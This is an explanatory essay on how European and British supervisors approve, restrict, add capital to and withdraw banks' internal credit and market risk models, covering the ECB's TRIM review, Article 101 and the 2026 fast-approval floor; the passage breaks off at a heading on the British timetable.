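# Conditional approval, capital add-ons and withdrawal of permission for bank internal risk models, with analogues for AI developers

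## Why banks need permission to use their own risk models

A bank must fund part of its business with its owners' money, called capital, and the legal minimum depends on how risky its loans and trades are. Many large banks measure that risk with their own statistical models, known as internal models. A lower risk estimate lowers the minimum, so a bank needs its supervisor's formal permission to use its model for this purpose. A supervisor that finds the model weak can restrict the permission, require extra capital or withdraw the permission. Developers of artificial intelligence are in a loosely similar position because they run many of the tests used to decide which safeguards their own systems need.

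### Capital and the CET1 ratio

Capital is money that a bank has no duty to repay. It comes mainly from selling shares and from keeping profits instead of paying them out. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Deposits make up 64% of those banks' funding, bonds 17% and capital 7%, according to *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology* by Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board (Buch, 2025). On these proportions, a bank that loses 5% of its assets has used up most of its shareholders' stake but can still repay every depositor and bondholder, while a bank that loses 10% cannot repay them all.

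Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue give a bank's lenders little reason to worry about how much it borrows. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) traces the need for capital rules to these safety nets. Supervisors therefore ask banks to hold more capital than the banks would choose themselves. *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that shareholders can absorb unexpected losses in all but very unlikely scenarios.

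A bank's minimum capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are its exposures, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which supervisors from many countries agree common standards, sets the international minimum. Under its *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's total capital must be at least 8% of the sum of its RWA for credit risk, market risk and operational risk. At least 4.5 of those 8 percentage points must be common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital, which is essentially shares and retained profits. Certain kinds of long-term debt that can take losses may fill part of the rest.

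A bank's CET1 ratio is its CET1 divided by its RWA, and it is the figure that investors and supervisors watch most closely. Supervisors add buffers and bank-specific requirements to the Basel minimum, which brought the average required ratio for the banks the ECB supervises to around 11.2% in 2026, according to Dzezulskis and colleagues. The banks' actual average was 16.1%, according to Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements*. In November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would keep requirements broadly stable for 2027.

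A bank can raise its capital ratio by adding capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets (RWA). It can reduce its RWA by taking less risk or by producing lower estimates of the same risk.

### Two ways to set a risk weight

Under the standardised approach, the bank looks up each loan's risk weight, a percentage the regulator sets in advance for that type of loan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) describes the assumptions behind these weights as relatively conservative. With an internal model, the bank estimates most or all of the inputs itself.

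The risk weight can make a large difference to how much capital a bank needs. Take a bank whose only business is a €20 billion mortgage book. At a risk weight of 35%, its RWA are €7 billion and it needs 8% of that, or €560 million, in capital. At 15%, the same mortgages produce RWA of €3 billion and it needs €240 million. The bank could pay the €320 million difference out to shareholders or use it to back a further €26.7 billion of mortgages at the 15% weight. If it instead kept the €560 million as CET1, its CET1 ratio would rise from 8% to 18.7%. A weight of 15% is low but plausible. Italian banks' modelled mortgages had an average weight of 18% in the ECB data behind *Some euro banks modelled lower mortgage risk in H1*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

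The use of internal models for credit risk is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, and it relies mainly on two estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. In the foundation version, the bank estimates the PD and takes the LGD from the rules, while in the advanced version it estimates both.

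A formula, the same for every bank, turns the bank's estimates into a risk weight. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, compares banks' models every year, and EBA (2026) reports a median PD of 0.76% and a median LGD of 17% for ordinary residential mortgages. The Basel formula for mortgages first converts the PD into the default rate in a very bad year, one that should come once in a thousand years. Here that rate is about 9.1%. The formula then subtracts the 0.76%, because the bank is supposed to cover ordinary losses out of its interest income and provisions. The remaining 8.3%, multiplied by the LGD of 17%, gives the capital the loan needs, about 1.4% of its value. Dividing by 8% expresses this as a risk weight of nearly 18%.

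The risk weight is sensitive to these estimates. Halving the PD to 0.38% lowers the weight to about 11%, and halving the LGD instead cuts the original weight in half.

Banks also model market risk, the risk of loss when prices move. The standard measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as one in a hundred. Counterparty credit risk is the risk that the other side of a derivative contract will default while it owes the bank money. The amount owed changes with the market, so the bank has to model the size of the exposure as well as the chance of default. The Basel standard no longer lets banks use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk, which includes fraud and failed computer systems.

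In June 2024, credit risk accounted for about 83% of the risk-weighted assets (RWA) of the banks the ECB supervises, and internal models produced about 60% of that share, according to the ECB (2025). So roughly half of the denominator of these banks' capital ratios came from their own credit models. Large banks use these models much more than smaller ones. Across the EU, the largest banks applied the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach to 57.6% of their performing loans and similar exposures, compared with 13.3% at smaller banks, according to the EBA.

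### Why supervisors allow models at all

Before the second Basel accord took effect in 2007, regulators sorted assets into a few broad classes and put a flat capital charge on each. A bank that lent to the safest company in a class needed as much capital as one that lent to the riskiest, and it earned less interest. The charge favoured the riskier loan within each class, which defeats the purpose of a capital rule. A model that distinguishes between the two companies removes that distortion. Regulators have since refined the standardised approach but have not eliminated the problem. In 2024, EU legislators wrote that the version they were replacing sometimes overstated credit risk and sometimes understated it.

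The other argument is that requiring permission encourages banks to manage their risks better. To qualify for the IRB approach, a bank needs an extensive risk management system, which the supervisor must certify. Behn and colleagues report that German supervisors did not approve a model until they were comfortable with its reliability, which often meant waiting for the bank to collect more data. The reward for this work was the prospect of lower capital requirements. It is hard to measure how much banks' risk management improves as a result, and I would not put much weight on claims that the matter is settled.

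A country can comply with the Basel standard without allowing any internal models, and the United States has moved some way in that direction. In 2026, American regulators proposed abolishing the model-based "advanced approaches" for the largest banks, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The proposal would keep internal models for market risk, but only with supervisory approval and only for trading desks whose models are robust enough, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher.

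### Why supervisors distrust them

A bank gains when its own model gives a low risk estimate. This incentive matters more because supervisors cannot easily check the estimate. Many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters in total, and it takes many years to distinguish a default probability of 0.4% from one of 0.5%.

Behn and colleagues tested whether the incentive affects banks' estimates. German banks moved to the IRB approach one portfolio at a time, so for some years a company could have a loan from one bank in a portfolio that had already moved and a loan from a second bank in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's probability of default (PD) over the next year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the PDs that counted towards capital were 22 to 29% lower than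 those that did not. At the median PD, that difference cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Interest rates on the loans with the lower PDs were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were no safer. The gap was widest where banks gained most from a low estimate, which was at banks short of capital and for companies with low PDs, where a small cut in the estimate reduces required capital proportionally more. An existing loan's PD did not change significantly when it moved to the IRB approach, and the underestimation was worse in loans made after the reform, so the study does not show that staff lowered estimates by hand. Behn and colleagues compare their findings to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for hitting it.

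They also calculate that the banks' capital requirement for modelled loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if it had been based on actual default rates. This figure calls for more caution than the comparison between banks, because the data end in 2012 and include a severe recession. A PD is supposed to reflect a long-run average, so some shortfall is expected in bad years, although the same pattern appeared in every year studied.

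More recent evidence is milder. Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) concluded that the models could stay in use, but that the resulting restrictions and model changes would raise the RWA they covered by about 12%. In the EBA's latest comparison, average PDs are above the average default rate of the past ten years in every class of loan it examined. But national supervisors and the ECB still judged around 10 to 13% of estimates in several portfolios to be low without justification, while the share judged high without justification rarely passed 5%. If banks were making only honest mistakes, the two figures would probably be closer.

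A second complaint is that different banks' models produce different estimates for the same risk. Some variation is legitimate, because banks lend to different people against different collateral. To see how much of the variation could be explained by risk, the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their ten-year default rates. The average estimated probability of default (PD) was higher in groups with higher default rates, but PDs overlapped so widely between groups that past defaults alone could not explain the differences. Variation in estimates of loss given default (LGD) is even harder to explain. For loans to companies, the ratio of loans to collateral accounted for only 15% of the variation between banks.

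The spread of PDs has narrowed since 2015 for several classes of loan, and the EBA thinks supervisors' efforts to standardise modelling may be part of the reason. The spread of LGDs has barely changed. For market risk, an EBA announcement on its latest exercise, EBA (2026), reports that differences in VaR among 43 banks are at historically low levels. Differences remain wider for stressed VaR, which banks calculate from a period of market turmoil.

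### From permission to remedy

These doubts explain why permission comes before use and why supervision continues afterwards. According to the ECB's *Internal models*, supervisors investigate particular models and continuously monitor all of them. A bank must also get approval for any material change to a model it already uses. Under a reform from March 2026, the ECB will do more of its checking after a bank has made such a change, with safeguards in the meantime (ECB, 2026). The output floor also caps the total capital saving a bank can get from its models.

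A model can fall short because the bank deliberately skewed it or because the bank had too little data, and the supervisor often cannot tell which. Most remedies work in either case because they address the missing capital and the model's repair, not the bank's motive. They are also routine. Of the 253 decisions that followed the ECB's review, 74% restricted a model's use or changed its output.

The table is ordered roughly from mildest to most severe. A large multiplier on a bank's main mortgage model can cost the bank far more than moving a small portfolio to the standardised approach, and the multiplier, add-on and floor have no fixed order of severity.

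| Remedy | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Advises a change, with no deadline or legal force |
| Obligation | Orders a repair by a deadline, while the bank goes on using the model |
| Condition | Holds back the permission until the bank has met a requirement |
| Limitation | Restricts the model's use, or changes its output, from the day the permission takes effect |
| Multiplier | Scales up the model's output or one of its inputs |
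| Add-on | Adds an amount to the model's output, to RWA or to the capital requirement |
| Floor | Sets a minimum below which the model cannot take the requirement |
| Partial use | Leaves the model in place for some portfolios or trading desks and puts the rest on the standardised approach |
| Revocation | Withdraws the permission |

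## Deciding that a model is deficient, and how badly

Before choosing any of these remedies, a supervisor has to establish what is wrong with the model and how serious the fault is. Suspicion can start with a scheduled review, a comparison with other banks, losses that the model failed to predict or a report from the bank itself. The ECB usually takes more than six months to turn a suspicion into a formal finding that the bank has had a chance to dispute.

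### Where suspicion starts

Under Article 101 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors must review at least every three years whether each bank still meets the requirements for using its models. They must look particularly at changes in the bank's business and at new products, because a model that suited the bank's old customers may not suit its new ones. They must also check that the bank's techniques are up to date.

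An on-site investigation goes much deeper, but most investigations start with a request from the bank. In its annual report for 2025, the ECB (2026) counted 77 new investigations of internal models, 66 of them into credit risk. More than 90% followed a bank's application to use a new model or to change or extend an existing one, and the ECB initiated only about 5% itself. Many of the changes were repairs required after earlier investigations. But a bank content with its model's low estimates has little reason to apply for a change, so some of the models that most need an investigation may go longest without one.

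The ECB is trying to correct this. In *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025), it promised to start more investigations itself into areas of concern and outliers. Since 1 October 2026, a material change to a credit risk model no longer automatically triggers a visit. The ECB expects this to free inspectors to examine models that stand out in comparisons between banks or that may show weaknesses as the economy changes.

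Article 101 requires the EBA to compare how different banks' models treat similar risks and to publish benchmarks, which supervisors must take into account when they review permissions. An unusually low estimate justifies a closer look but does not prove a fault. Comparing banks also cannot reveal an error they all share, such as reliance on data from the same long boom.

Backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened, avoids that problem. It works best for market risk because every trading day is a new test. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a one-in-a-hundred VaR on two or three days. If losses on different days are independent, an accurate model would have ten or more such days in only about one year in 4,000, so a year like that is clearer evidence of a deficient model than supervisors usually get about a PD.

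The EU has softened the required response to a bad backtest. Under the original Article 101, when numerous excess losses showed that a model was no longer accurate enough, supervisors had to revoke the permission or take measures to make the bank improve the model promptly. The amended text has applied since 9 July 2024, according to Better Regulation's *Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*. It applies to each trading desk separately and adds a profit and loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model can account for the daily gains and losses that the bank's pricing systems produce. If a desk's results show that the model is no longer accurate enough, supervisors must review the conditions of the permission or take measures to have the model improved. They can still revoke the permission under another paragraph of the article. The desk-level tests are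 part of new market risk rules that the EU has postponed until 1 January 2027.

Finally, banks report on themselves. Each bank has an internal validation function, staff who check models independently of the people who build them, and the ECB follows up on the deficiencies they find. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also requires a written attestation. *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approaches* (PRA, 2013) requires a senior manager to attest every year that the bank's permitted models comply with the rules and the PRA's guidance or, where a model does not comply, that the bank has a credible plan to fix it and is carrying it out. Normally no more than two managers cover all of a bank's credit risk models, so it is hard to spread responsibility across a committee. But the attestations depend on the bank's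 own checks, which inspectors often find weak.

### The decision path in Article 101

Once a supervisor concludes that a bank no longer meets the requirements for using a model, the fourth paragraph of Article 101 sets out what has to happen:

1. The bank can try to show that the effect of the breach is immaterial, where the EU's capital rules allow for this. If it convinces the supervisor, it need not present a repair plan.
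2. Otherwise the bank must present a plan to restore compliance, with a deadline.
3. If the plan is unlikely to achieve full compliance, or the deadline is inappropriate, the supervisor must require a better one.
4. If the bank is unlikely to restore compliance by an appropriate deadline, the supervisor must revoke the permission or limit it. A limited permission covers only the areas that already comply or that can comply in time.

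The burden of proof is on the bank, which has to show that a breach is immaterial. The last step depends on a forecast, so the supervisor can act on a plainly failing plan before its deadline passes. The article requires the supervisor to act at each step, but the words "appropriate" and "unlikely" leave it a lot of room to decide when. A sympathetic supervisor could send a plan back for improvement several times before concluding that the bank will not comply in time.

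The path deals with compliance, and a bank with poor documentation breaches the rules even if its estimates are good. Where a model has material deficiencies in how it captures risk, the first paragraph of Article 101 also applies. Supervisors must then either make sure the bank corrects the deficiencies or take steps to limit their consequences, such as imposing higher multipliers or capital add-ons. A supervisor can therefore accept a two-year repair plan and still raise the bank's capital requirement in the meantime.

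### The British test of materiality

Article 101 does not define an immaterial breach. The PRA goes further in *Permission to use the IRB approach* (2024), the second chapter of its supervisory statement SS4/24, *Credit risk internal ratings based approach* (2024). The statement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under SS4/24, a bank that applies for permission must show that it "materially" complies with the rules. The PRA's older guidance refers to a bank meeting the requirements, so the new wording makes explicit that a bank with minor breaches can have permission. But the PRA will treat non-compliance as immaterial only if it has a minimal impact on both the quantitative and the qualitative aspects of the bank's IRB approach. A failure to have the model independently checked, for example, can be material even if it leaves RWA unchanged.

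The older guidance also expects a bank to show that the combined effect of all its breaches is immaterial, because assessing each breach separately would leave an obvious loophole. If a bank has eight breaches that each understate its RWA by 0.5%, any one of them might look trivial, but together they understate RWA by about 4%. A bank with a true CET1 ratio of 13.5% would then report about 14%.

A materially non-compliant bank must send the PRA a repair plan, much as in the EU. The PRA also expects a plan from a bank that departs materially from its guidance, whereas the Article 101 process starts only when a bank fails to meet the requirements themselves. But an EU plan must aim for full compliance, while a British plan to correct a departure from guidance need only make the effect immaterial. It is not obvious which regime is stricter overall. "Minimal" has no numerical threshold, so a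 lot depends on how the PRA applies the word after January.

### From investigation to formal finding

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) describes how the ECB gathers evidence that will withstand a challenge. The ECB (2026) expects to publish a revised version by the end of 2026, so some details may change.

A head of mission leads each investigation. The bank's joint supervisory team, which supervises it day to day, can supply members of the investigation team but not its leader. The ECB usually notifies the bank a few weeks before the start, and at least five working days ahead, but it can arrive unannounced if necessary. The inspectors send a first request for documents and data, then hold a kick-off meeting at the bank.

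Inspectors interview staff during the fieldwork, and at least two inspectors attend any significant interview. They walk through a process from beginning to end to see whether staff follow the bank's procedures. They also examine samples of individual loans, redo calculations and have the bank run its model under historical and hypothetical market conditions. They keep an audit trail for each weakness.

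Fieldwork typically lasts 4 to 16 weeks, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). For on-site investigations of all kinds, the average time from kick-off to final report was 33 weeks in 2025 and has fallen to 29 weeks in 2026. Much of that time is spent writing and checking the report. Before the bank sees a draft, a central ECB division and the national supervisor check it for consistency with reports on other banks.

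The inspectors give each finding one of four grades:

| Grade | Impact |
|---|---|
| F1 | Low |
| F2 | Moderate |
| F3 | High |
| F4 | Very high |

The grade reflects the finding's actual or potential impact on the bank's finances, its capital or capital requirement, its governance, or its risk control and management. The guide gives no numerical thresholds, so an F3 can mean a large capital shortfall or a breakdown in governance that has not yet cost the bank any money.

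The grade also affects how closely the ECB follows up. *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the banks the ECB supervises had around 12,000 remedial measures outstanding at the end of 2025, an average of about 100 each. Since 2025 a bank has been able to close measures for low-severity findings itself, without sending the ECB any documents, so a dispute over whether a finding is an F1 or an F3 is partly about whether anyone will check the repair.

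The bank can object at the exit meeting, where the head of mission presents the draft report, and in writing over the following two weeks. Its written comments go in a three-column table that lists each disputed passage, the bank's comment and the head of mission's reply. The completed table becomes an annex to the final report.

The other opportunity comes later, because the report does not bind the bank. The ECB's internal models division, not the inspection team, uses it to draft a decision, which may include conditions, limitations or obligations. Once the ECB's Supervisory Board accepts the draft, the bank has a formal right to be heard on it, usually for two weeks, though it can ask for longer. The division then revises the draft if it thinks the bank has a point and returns it to the board. The decision is adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects, and it takes effect immediately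 on adoption. In practice, the bank disputes the facts during the first period and the remedy during the second.

### What the ECB found when it checked 65 banks

The ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), completed in 2021, applied this kind of scrutiny on a much larger scale. It aimed to find out whether banks' models met the rules and whether their results were reliable and comparable.

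Banks used too many models for the ECB and national supervisors to inspect them all. For credit risk, the supervisors chose the most material and critical models. For market risk and counterparty credit risk, they covered nearly all the models and essentially every bank with a permitted model.

The 200 investigations led to more than 5,800 findings, and about 30% of them were F3 or F4. The table shows how often investigators recorded at least one F3 or F4 finding on each subject.

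| Subject | Share with at least one F3 or F4 finding |
|---|---|
| PD, retail and small-business loans | 67% of investigations |
| LGD, retail and small-business loans | 95% of investigations that reviewed LGD |
| PD or LGD, loans to larger companies and banks and specialised lending | 96% of investigations |
| VaR and stressed VaR methods | About 60% of market risk investigations |
| Models of default and downgrade risk in trading books | Just over 80% of banks that used them |
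| Validation and governance, counterparty credit risk | 60% of investigations |

For retail and small-business loans, banks were much better at estimating how often borrowers default than how large the resulting losses would be. More than 70% of investigations found no severe problems in how banks calculated one-year default rates and their long-run averages. The problems with estimating the probability of default came in later steps, where models did not separate good borrowers from bad ones well enough and estimates did not fully reflect long-run default rates.

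Every investigation of LGD models found some fault in how the bank calculated its actual losses on past defaults, and 42% found severe faults in how the model distinguished between loans with high and low losses. Scarce data probably explains part of this. Every loan provides evidence about PD each year, but only defaulted loans provide evidence about LGD, and the bank may need years to recover what it can and learn the final loss. Larger companies rarely default, and some banks had such difficulty finding representative data that they did not base their LGD estimates for these loans on actual losses at all.

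The ECB warns that some of the 5,800 findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently in the past, or because there was no clear guidance. In other cases a bank's practice departed from EBA standards that were still in draft. A bank that had followed its national supervisor's interpretation could therefore receive a finding for doing so. Such a finding may still mean that the bank's capital requirement is too low, but it is poor evidence of carelessness or manipulation. In a separate review of general practices such as validation and the management of model changes, every bank received a letter saying that some of its practices did not match the ECB's understanding of the rules. Because this happened to every bank, the ECB's interpretation was probably part of the reason.

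The count also depends on what inspectors choose to record. TRIM produced about 29 findings per investigation, including those from the review of general practices, and roughly nine were severe. In 2025 the average was 16, of which just under eight were severe. Severe findings therefore hardly changed, while minor ones fell by more than half. Models may have improved a little, but supervisors have also become more selective about what they record, as Narring and colleagues explain. The 2025 investigations also covered a different mix of models, most of which banks had just revised.

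### Three kinds of failure

A severity grade indicates how urgent a finding is, but not which remedy fits it. To choose a remedy, the supervisor needs to know whether it can measure the model's error, whether nobody can, or whether the problem is instead the bank's control over the model.

The easiest case is a model that understates risk by a known amount. Suppose inspectors find that a bank left some defaults out of its mortgage data, and that including them raises the average PD from 0.38% to 0.76%. With an LGD of 17%, the risk weight rises from about 11% to about 18%. On a €20 billion mortgage book, that adds about €1.4 billion to RWA and about €110 million to the capital requirement at 8%. The supervisor can double the PDs until the bank has corrected its data. The bank can keep using the model in the meantime, because the model may still rank borrowers well.

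A supervisor cannot make a correction like that when nobody can measure the error. Suppose a bank has lent to 500 large companies and two of them default in a year. The observed default rate is 0.4%, but even if defaults are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The bank also has only two losses from which to estimate LGD. Any multiplier the supervisor chose would look more precise than it was. It is better to use a remedy that does not depend on the estimate, such as a floor, a fixed LGD or the standardised approach. After TRIM the ECB imposed such backstops on a number of LGD models for loans to larger companies and banks.

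The PRA deals with a similar problem in mortgages, where banks may have no data from a serious downturn for buy-to-let, self-certified and sub-prime loans. It expects banks to model how these loans would have performed over a full economic cycle, including conditions as bad as those of the early 1990s, and to add a margin of conservatism. It then checks whether the resulting PDs are high enough by comparing them with those on similar mortgages in the bank's prime portfolio. This comparison can show when a bank has assumed that its riskier loans are nearly as safe as its ordinary ones, though it cannot establish the true PD.

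Failures of control are harder to translate into capital, because the model may still be accurate. The bank may have validators who cannot challenge the people who built the model, data that nobody is responsible for, or documentation too thin for anyone else to follow. These problems are common. In 2025 the categories "model description", "processes" and "validation" had the most findings for every type of risk. During TRIM, every investigation of counterparty credit risk found some fault in validation or governance. A capital add-on may protect creditors while such a fault persists, but the bank has to change how it works to fix it, so the natural remedy is an obligation with a deadline.

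If a bank's validators are ineffective, the supervisor also has less reason to trust their reports, the managers' attestations and the bank's arguments that a breach is immaterial. Weak controls now matter more when a bank changes a credit risk model, because the ECB's new process relies on the bank's own control function to confirm credibly that the changed model complies before the bank starts using it.

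## Approving a model with conditions, limits and deadlines

A supervisor that finds faults in a model can usually still approve it with terms attached. The ECB uses four kinds of terms, which differ in whether they bind the bank and when they start to affect it. Until 1 October 2026, the ECB normally inspected a changed credit risk model before setting the terms. Since then, a bank can usually start using the changed model first, but a floor holds back most of any capital saving until inspectors have examined the change.

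### Four instruments applied to one model

In its guide to inspections, the ECB distinguishes conditions, limitations and obligations by how they affect a bank's permission for its model. A condition suspends permission to use, change or extend a model until the bank has taken a specific step. A limitation can bar the model from certain portfolios, or change one of its parameters or the resulting capital requirement, and it usually applies immediately. An obligation sets a deadline for fixing a problem without affecting the use of the model. Conditions and obligations are meant to make the bank comply with a legal requirement, whereas a recommendation is only advice.

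Conditions, limitations and obligations are binding. If a bank breaks a limitation, or cannot prove by the deadline that it has met an obligation, the ECB may reconsider the permission and revoke all or part of it. The ECB has little need of this power to enforce conditions, because the bank cannot use the new model until it has met them.

Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to small businesses. Its current model gives these loans an average risk weight of 60%, so their RWA is €6 billion. The bank applies to replace it with a model that gives an average weight of 50%. Inspectors find three faults in the new model, and on 1 March the ECB approves it on the following terms.

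| Fault | Instrument | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's computer system loses some missed payments before they reach the model | Condition | Repair the system before using the new model |
| The LGD estimates omit some of the legal costs of recovering loans | Limitation | Multiply every LGD by 1.1 from the first day of use |
| The same omission | Obligation | Recalculate past losses, with all costs included, by 1 March next year |
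| The interest rate for discounting money recovered years after a default departs from ECB guidance but breaks no law | Recommendation | Choose a rate in line with the guidance |

The bank keeps using the old model, with RWA of €6 billion, until it has repaired the computer system. If it finishes on 1 June, the permission and the limitation both take effect then. The new model would produce RWA of €5 billion without the limitation, but risk weights rise in proportion to LGD, so the multiplier brings the total to €5.5 billion. Over the next nine months the bank recalculates its past losses. If the missing legal costs turn out to raise LGDs by 6%, RWA fall to €5.3 billion once the ECB has accepted the correction and lifted the limitation. The bank is never required to change its discount rate.

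The result depended on which instrument the ECB used to address the fault. If the ECB had made recalculating losses a condition, the bank might have had to stay on the old model, at €6 billion, for the whole year. If it had imposed the obligation without the limitation, the bank would have reported €5 billion for nine months, €300 million less than the corrected figure.

How cautious a condition is depends on the model that stays in use while the bank meets it. If the old model had given these loans a risk weight of 45%, holding back the new one would have left the bank with a lower capital requirement than approving it despite its flaws.

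### Why an obligation usually comes with a limitation

Repairs to models are slow. According to the ECB, more than 40% of the obligations that followed TRIM gave the bank 12 to 18 months, a quarter gave less than a year, and the rest gave more than 18 months. If a fault makes the model understate risk, an obligation alone would let the bank hold too little capital until it fixed the model.

The ECB therefore treats the obligation as the main instrument and adds a limitation where a fault needs immediate action. The obligation requires the bank to repair the model, and the limitation covers the capital shortfall until the ECB confirms the repair. An obligation to improve a model's documentation usually needs no limitation, because there may be no capital shortfall.

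A limitation alone would give the bank adequate capital but would not fix the model. In the example, multiplying every LGD by 1.1 corrects the average, but the omitted legal costs are probably much larger for some loans than for others. The bank's requirement would still be too low for loans that are expensive to recover and too high for the rest, and over time the bank might shift its lending towards the loans that are expensive to recover.

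The pairing also affects how quickly the bank works. In the example, finishing the repair lowers RWA from €5.5 billion to €5.3 billion, which reduces the bank's capital requirement by €16 million at 8%, so the bank has a reason to finish early. If the multiplier had been 1.03, interim RWA would have been €5.15 billion and the repair would have raised it, so the bank would have gained by waiting until the deadline. This is one reason the size of a limitation matters.

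### Three kinds of obligation

The ECB sorts obligations by how much choice they leave the bank:

1. **Change.** The bank must alter its model or its procedures.
2. **Change or explain.** The bank must make the change unless it can supply evidence that none is needed.
3. **Analyse, justify and document.** The bank must provide further analysis or reasons, or better records of what it does.

The choice among them mostly depends on whether the law prescribes a method. The ECB usually orders a change when a bank departs from a prescribed method, such as the one for calculating one-year default rates. If the rules leave the method to the bank, the ECB more often asks for evidence or reasons. For instance, a bank may choose which characteristics its model uses to separate good borrowers from bad ones, and which historical period represents a downturn, but it has to be able to defend the choice.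 In the models for retail and small-business loans, about two-thirds of the findings on LGD led to an order to change.

Even an order to change a model does not always change the bank's capital requirement. Banks must add a margin to their estimates to allow for error. If a bank had left out a particular margin, the ECB told it to add one, which raised the estimate directly. If the bank had no procedure for setting margins, the ECB told it to create one, which might affect capital later or not at all.

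An obligation to analyse, justify and document is the easiest kind to satisfy without improving the model, since a bank can keep the same number and write a better defence of it. But the ECB cannot readily order a bank to make a particular choice when the law leaves that choice open, and the written analysis at least gives the next inspectors something to test.

The law also limits what the ECB can order. When a finding rested only on the ECB's own guidance, the ECB issued a recommendation instead of an obligation. In its review of general practices, it issued recommendations for 639 departures from its understanding of the rules and imposed obligations for only 45 findings. So the ECB may issue a recommendation about a problem it considers important because it has no binding rule to cite. Some recommendations concerned rules that had not yet taken effect, so a bank that ignored one would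 have to do the work later.

### What the TRIM decisions contained

Of the 253 decisions that followed TRIM, 74% contained at least one limitation and 30% approved a material change to a model. Fifty-nine were second decisions on models that already had one, and the ECB was still preparing 55 of the 253 when it published its report in April 2021.

These shares overlap, but at least 44% of the decisions must have imposed a limitation without approving a material change. The ECB therefore used limitations mainly to keep existing models in use while banks fixed them, and less often as a condition of approving a change.

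The limitations and approved changes together added an estimated €275 billion to banks' RWA. Banks' CET1 ratios fell by a median of 0.51 percentage points and an average of 0.71. In individual investigations, the RWA covered rose by a median of 10% but an average of 26%, so a minority of models must have needed very large corrections.

The €275 billion estimate leaves out the effect of the obligations, which depends on how each bank carries out its repairs. Part of the amount is also temporary, because limitations end. The estimate is best read as the immediate effect of the faults, and the lasting effect could be larger or smaller.

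When the ECB approved a material change, it normally required the bank to fix shortcomings that inspectors had found in the new model. Banks withdrew their applications in five investigations, and some others had already withdrawn before an investigation, when they realised that the new model would not meet the requirements. Inspection before approval therefore discouraged weak applications as well as finding faults.

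### Fast approval since October 2026

That work took a long time. Fixing a model often means changing it, so a bank could finish a repair the ECB had ordered and then have to wait for approval to use it. According to the EBA's *Final report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026), the number of material changes had strained supervisors' resources and caused undue delays, which held up the repair of deficiencies and left banks not knowing when they could use their improved models.

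The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes the same problem from the supervisor's side. Model supervision used a lot of specialist staff, and banks had to maintain several versions of a model while they waited for a decision. Since 2020 the ECB had matched the depth of each investigation to the importance and complexity of the request, but the queue remained long.

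The reform that the ECB announced in March 2026 moves its own assessment to after the change. For a material change to a credit risk model, the process now runs as follows:

1. The bank submits a complete application. Its internal control function must credibly confirm that the changed model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it.
2. The ECB approves the change, and the bank can start using the new model shortly after applying.
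3. If the new model produces lower risk weights, a floor limits the reduction. For a change to a model, the floor is 98% of the current risk weights. For an extension, which applies a model to additional portfolios or entities, it is 100%.
4. The ECB can lift the floor only after a targeted on-site investigation has thoroughly assessed the new model.

In cases it calls sensitive, the ECB can still make the bank wait for an investigation before using the new model. The fast process still does not cover a bank's first permission to use internal models, or models of market risk.

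Suppose a bank changes its model for a €20 billion portfolio and the average risk weight falls from 40% to 32%.

| | Average risk weight | RWA | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | €8.00 billion | €640 million |
| New model without the floor | 32% | €6.40 billion | €512 million |
| New model with the 98% floor | 39.2% | €7.84 billion | €627 million |

The bank gets a tenth of the saving immediately and the rest only if the investigation supports the new model. If the portfolio were its whole business and it had €1.12 billion of CET1, its CET1 ratio would rise from 14% to 14.3%, compared with 17.5% without the floor. An extension would bring no saving at first. For example, a bank that applied its mortgage model to a €5 billion portfolio with a standardised weight of 35% would have to keep RWA of €1.75 billion, even if the model produced a weight of 18%.

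In substance the floor is a limitation, because it changes the capital requirement from the day the permission takes effect. But an ordinary limitation responds to something inspectors have found, whereas the ECB now applies the floor before investigating the model. The bank also cannot remove the floor by fixing a problem. It has to wait for the ECB to investigate, and the ECB's announcement set no deadline for this. The ECB wants to reserve most investigations for higher risks, so a bank with a sound model and a modest reduction could wait a long time.

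The EBA has drafted a companion reform that would classify fewer changes as material, mainly by relying more on numerical thresholds. It justifies this partly by pointing out that the final Basel rules now put floors under banks' inputs and under the models' overall output. The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU, and it takes effect only once the EU has endorsed and published it. Banks only have to notify the ECB of non-material changes, so any change that is no longer classified as material will avoid both the approval process and the 98% floor.

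### The British timetable

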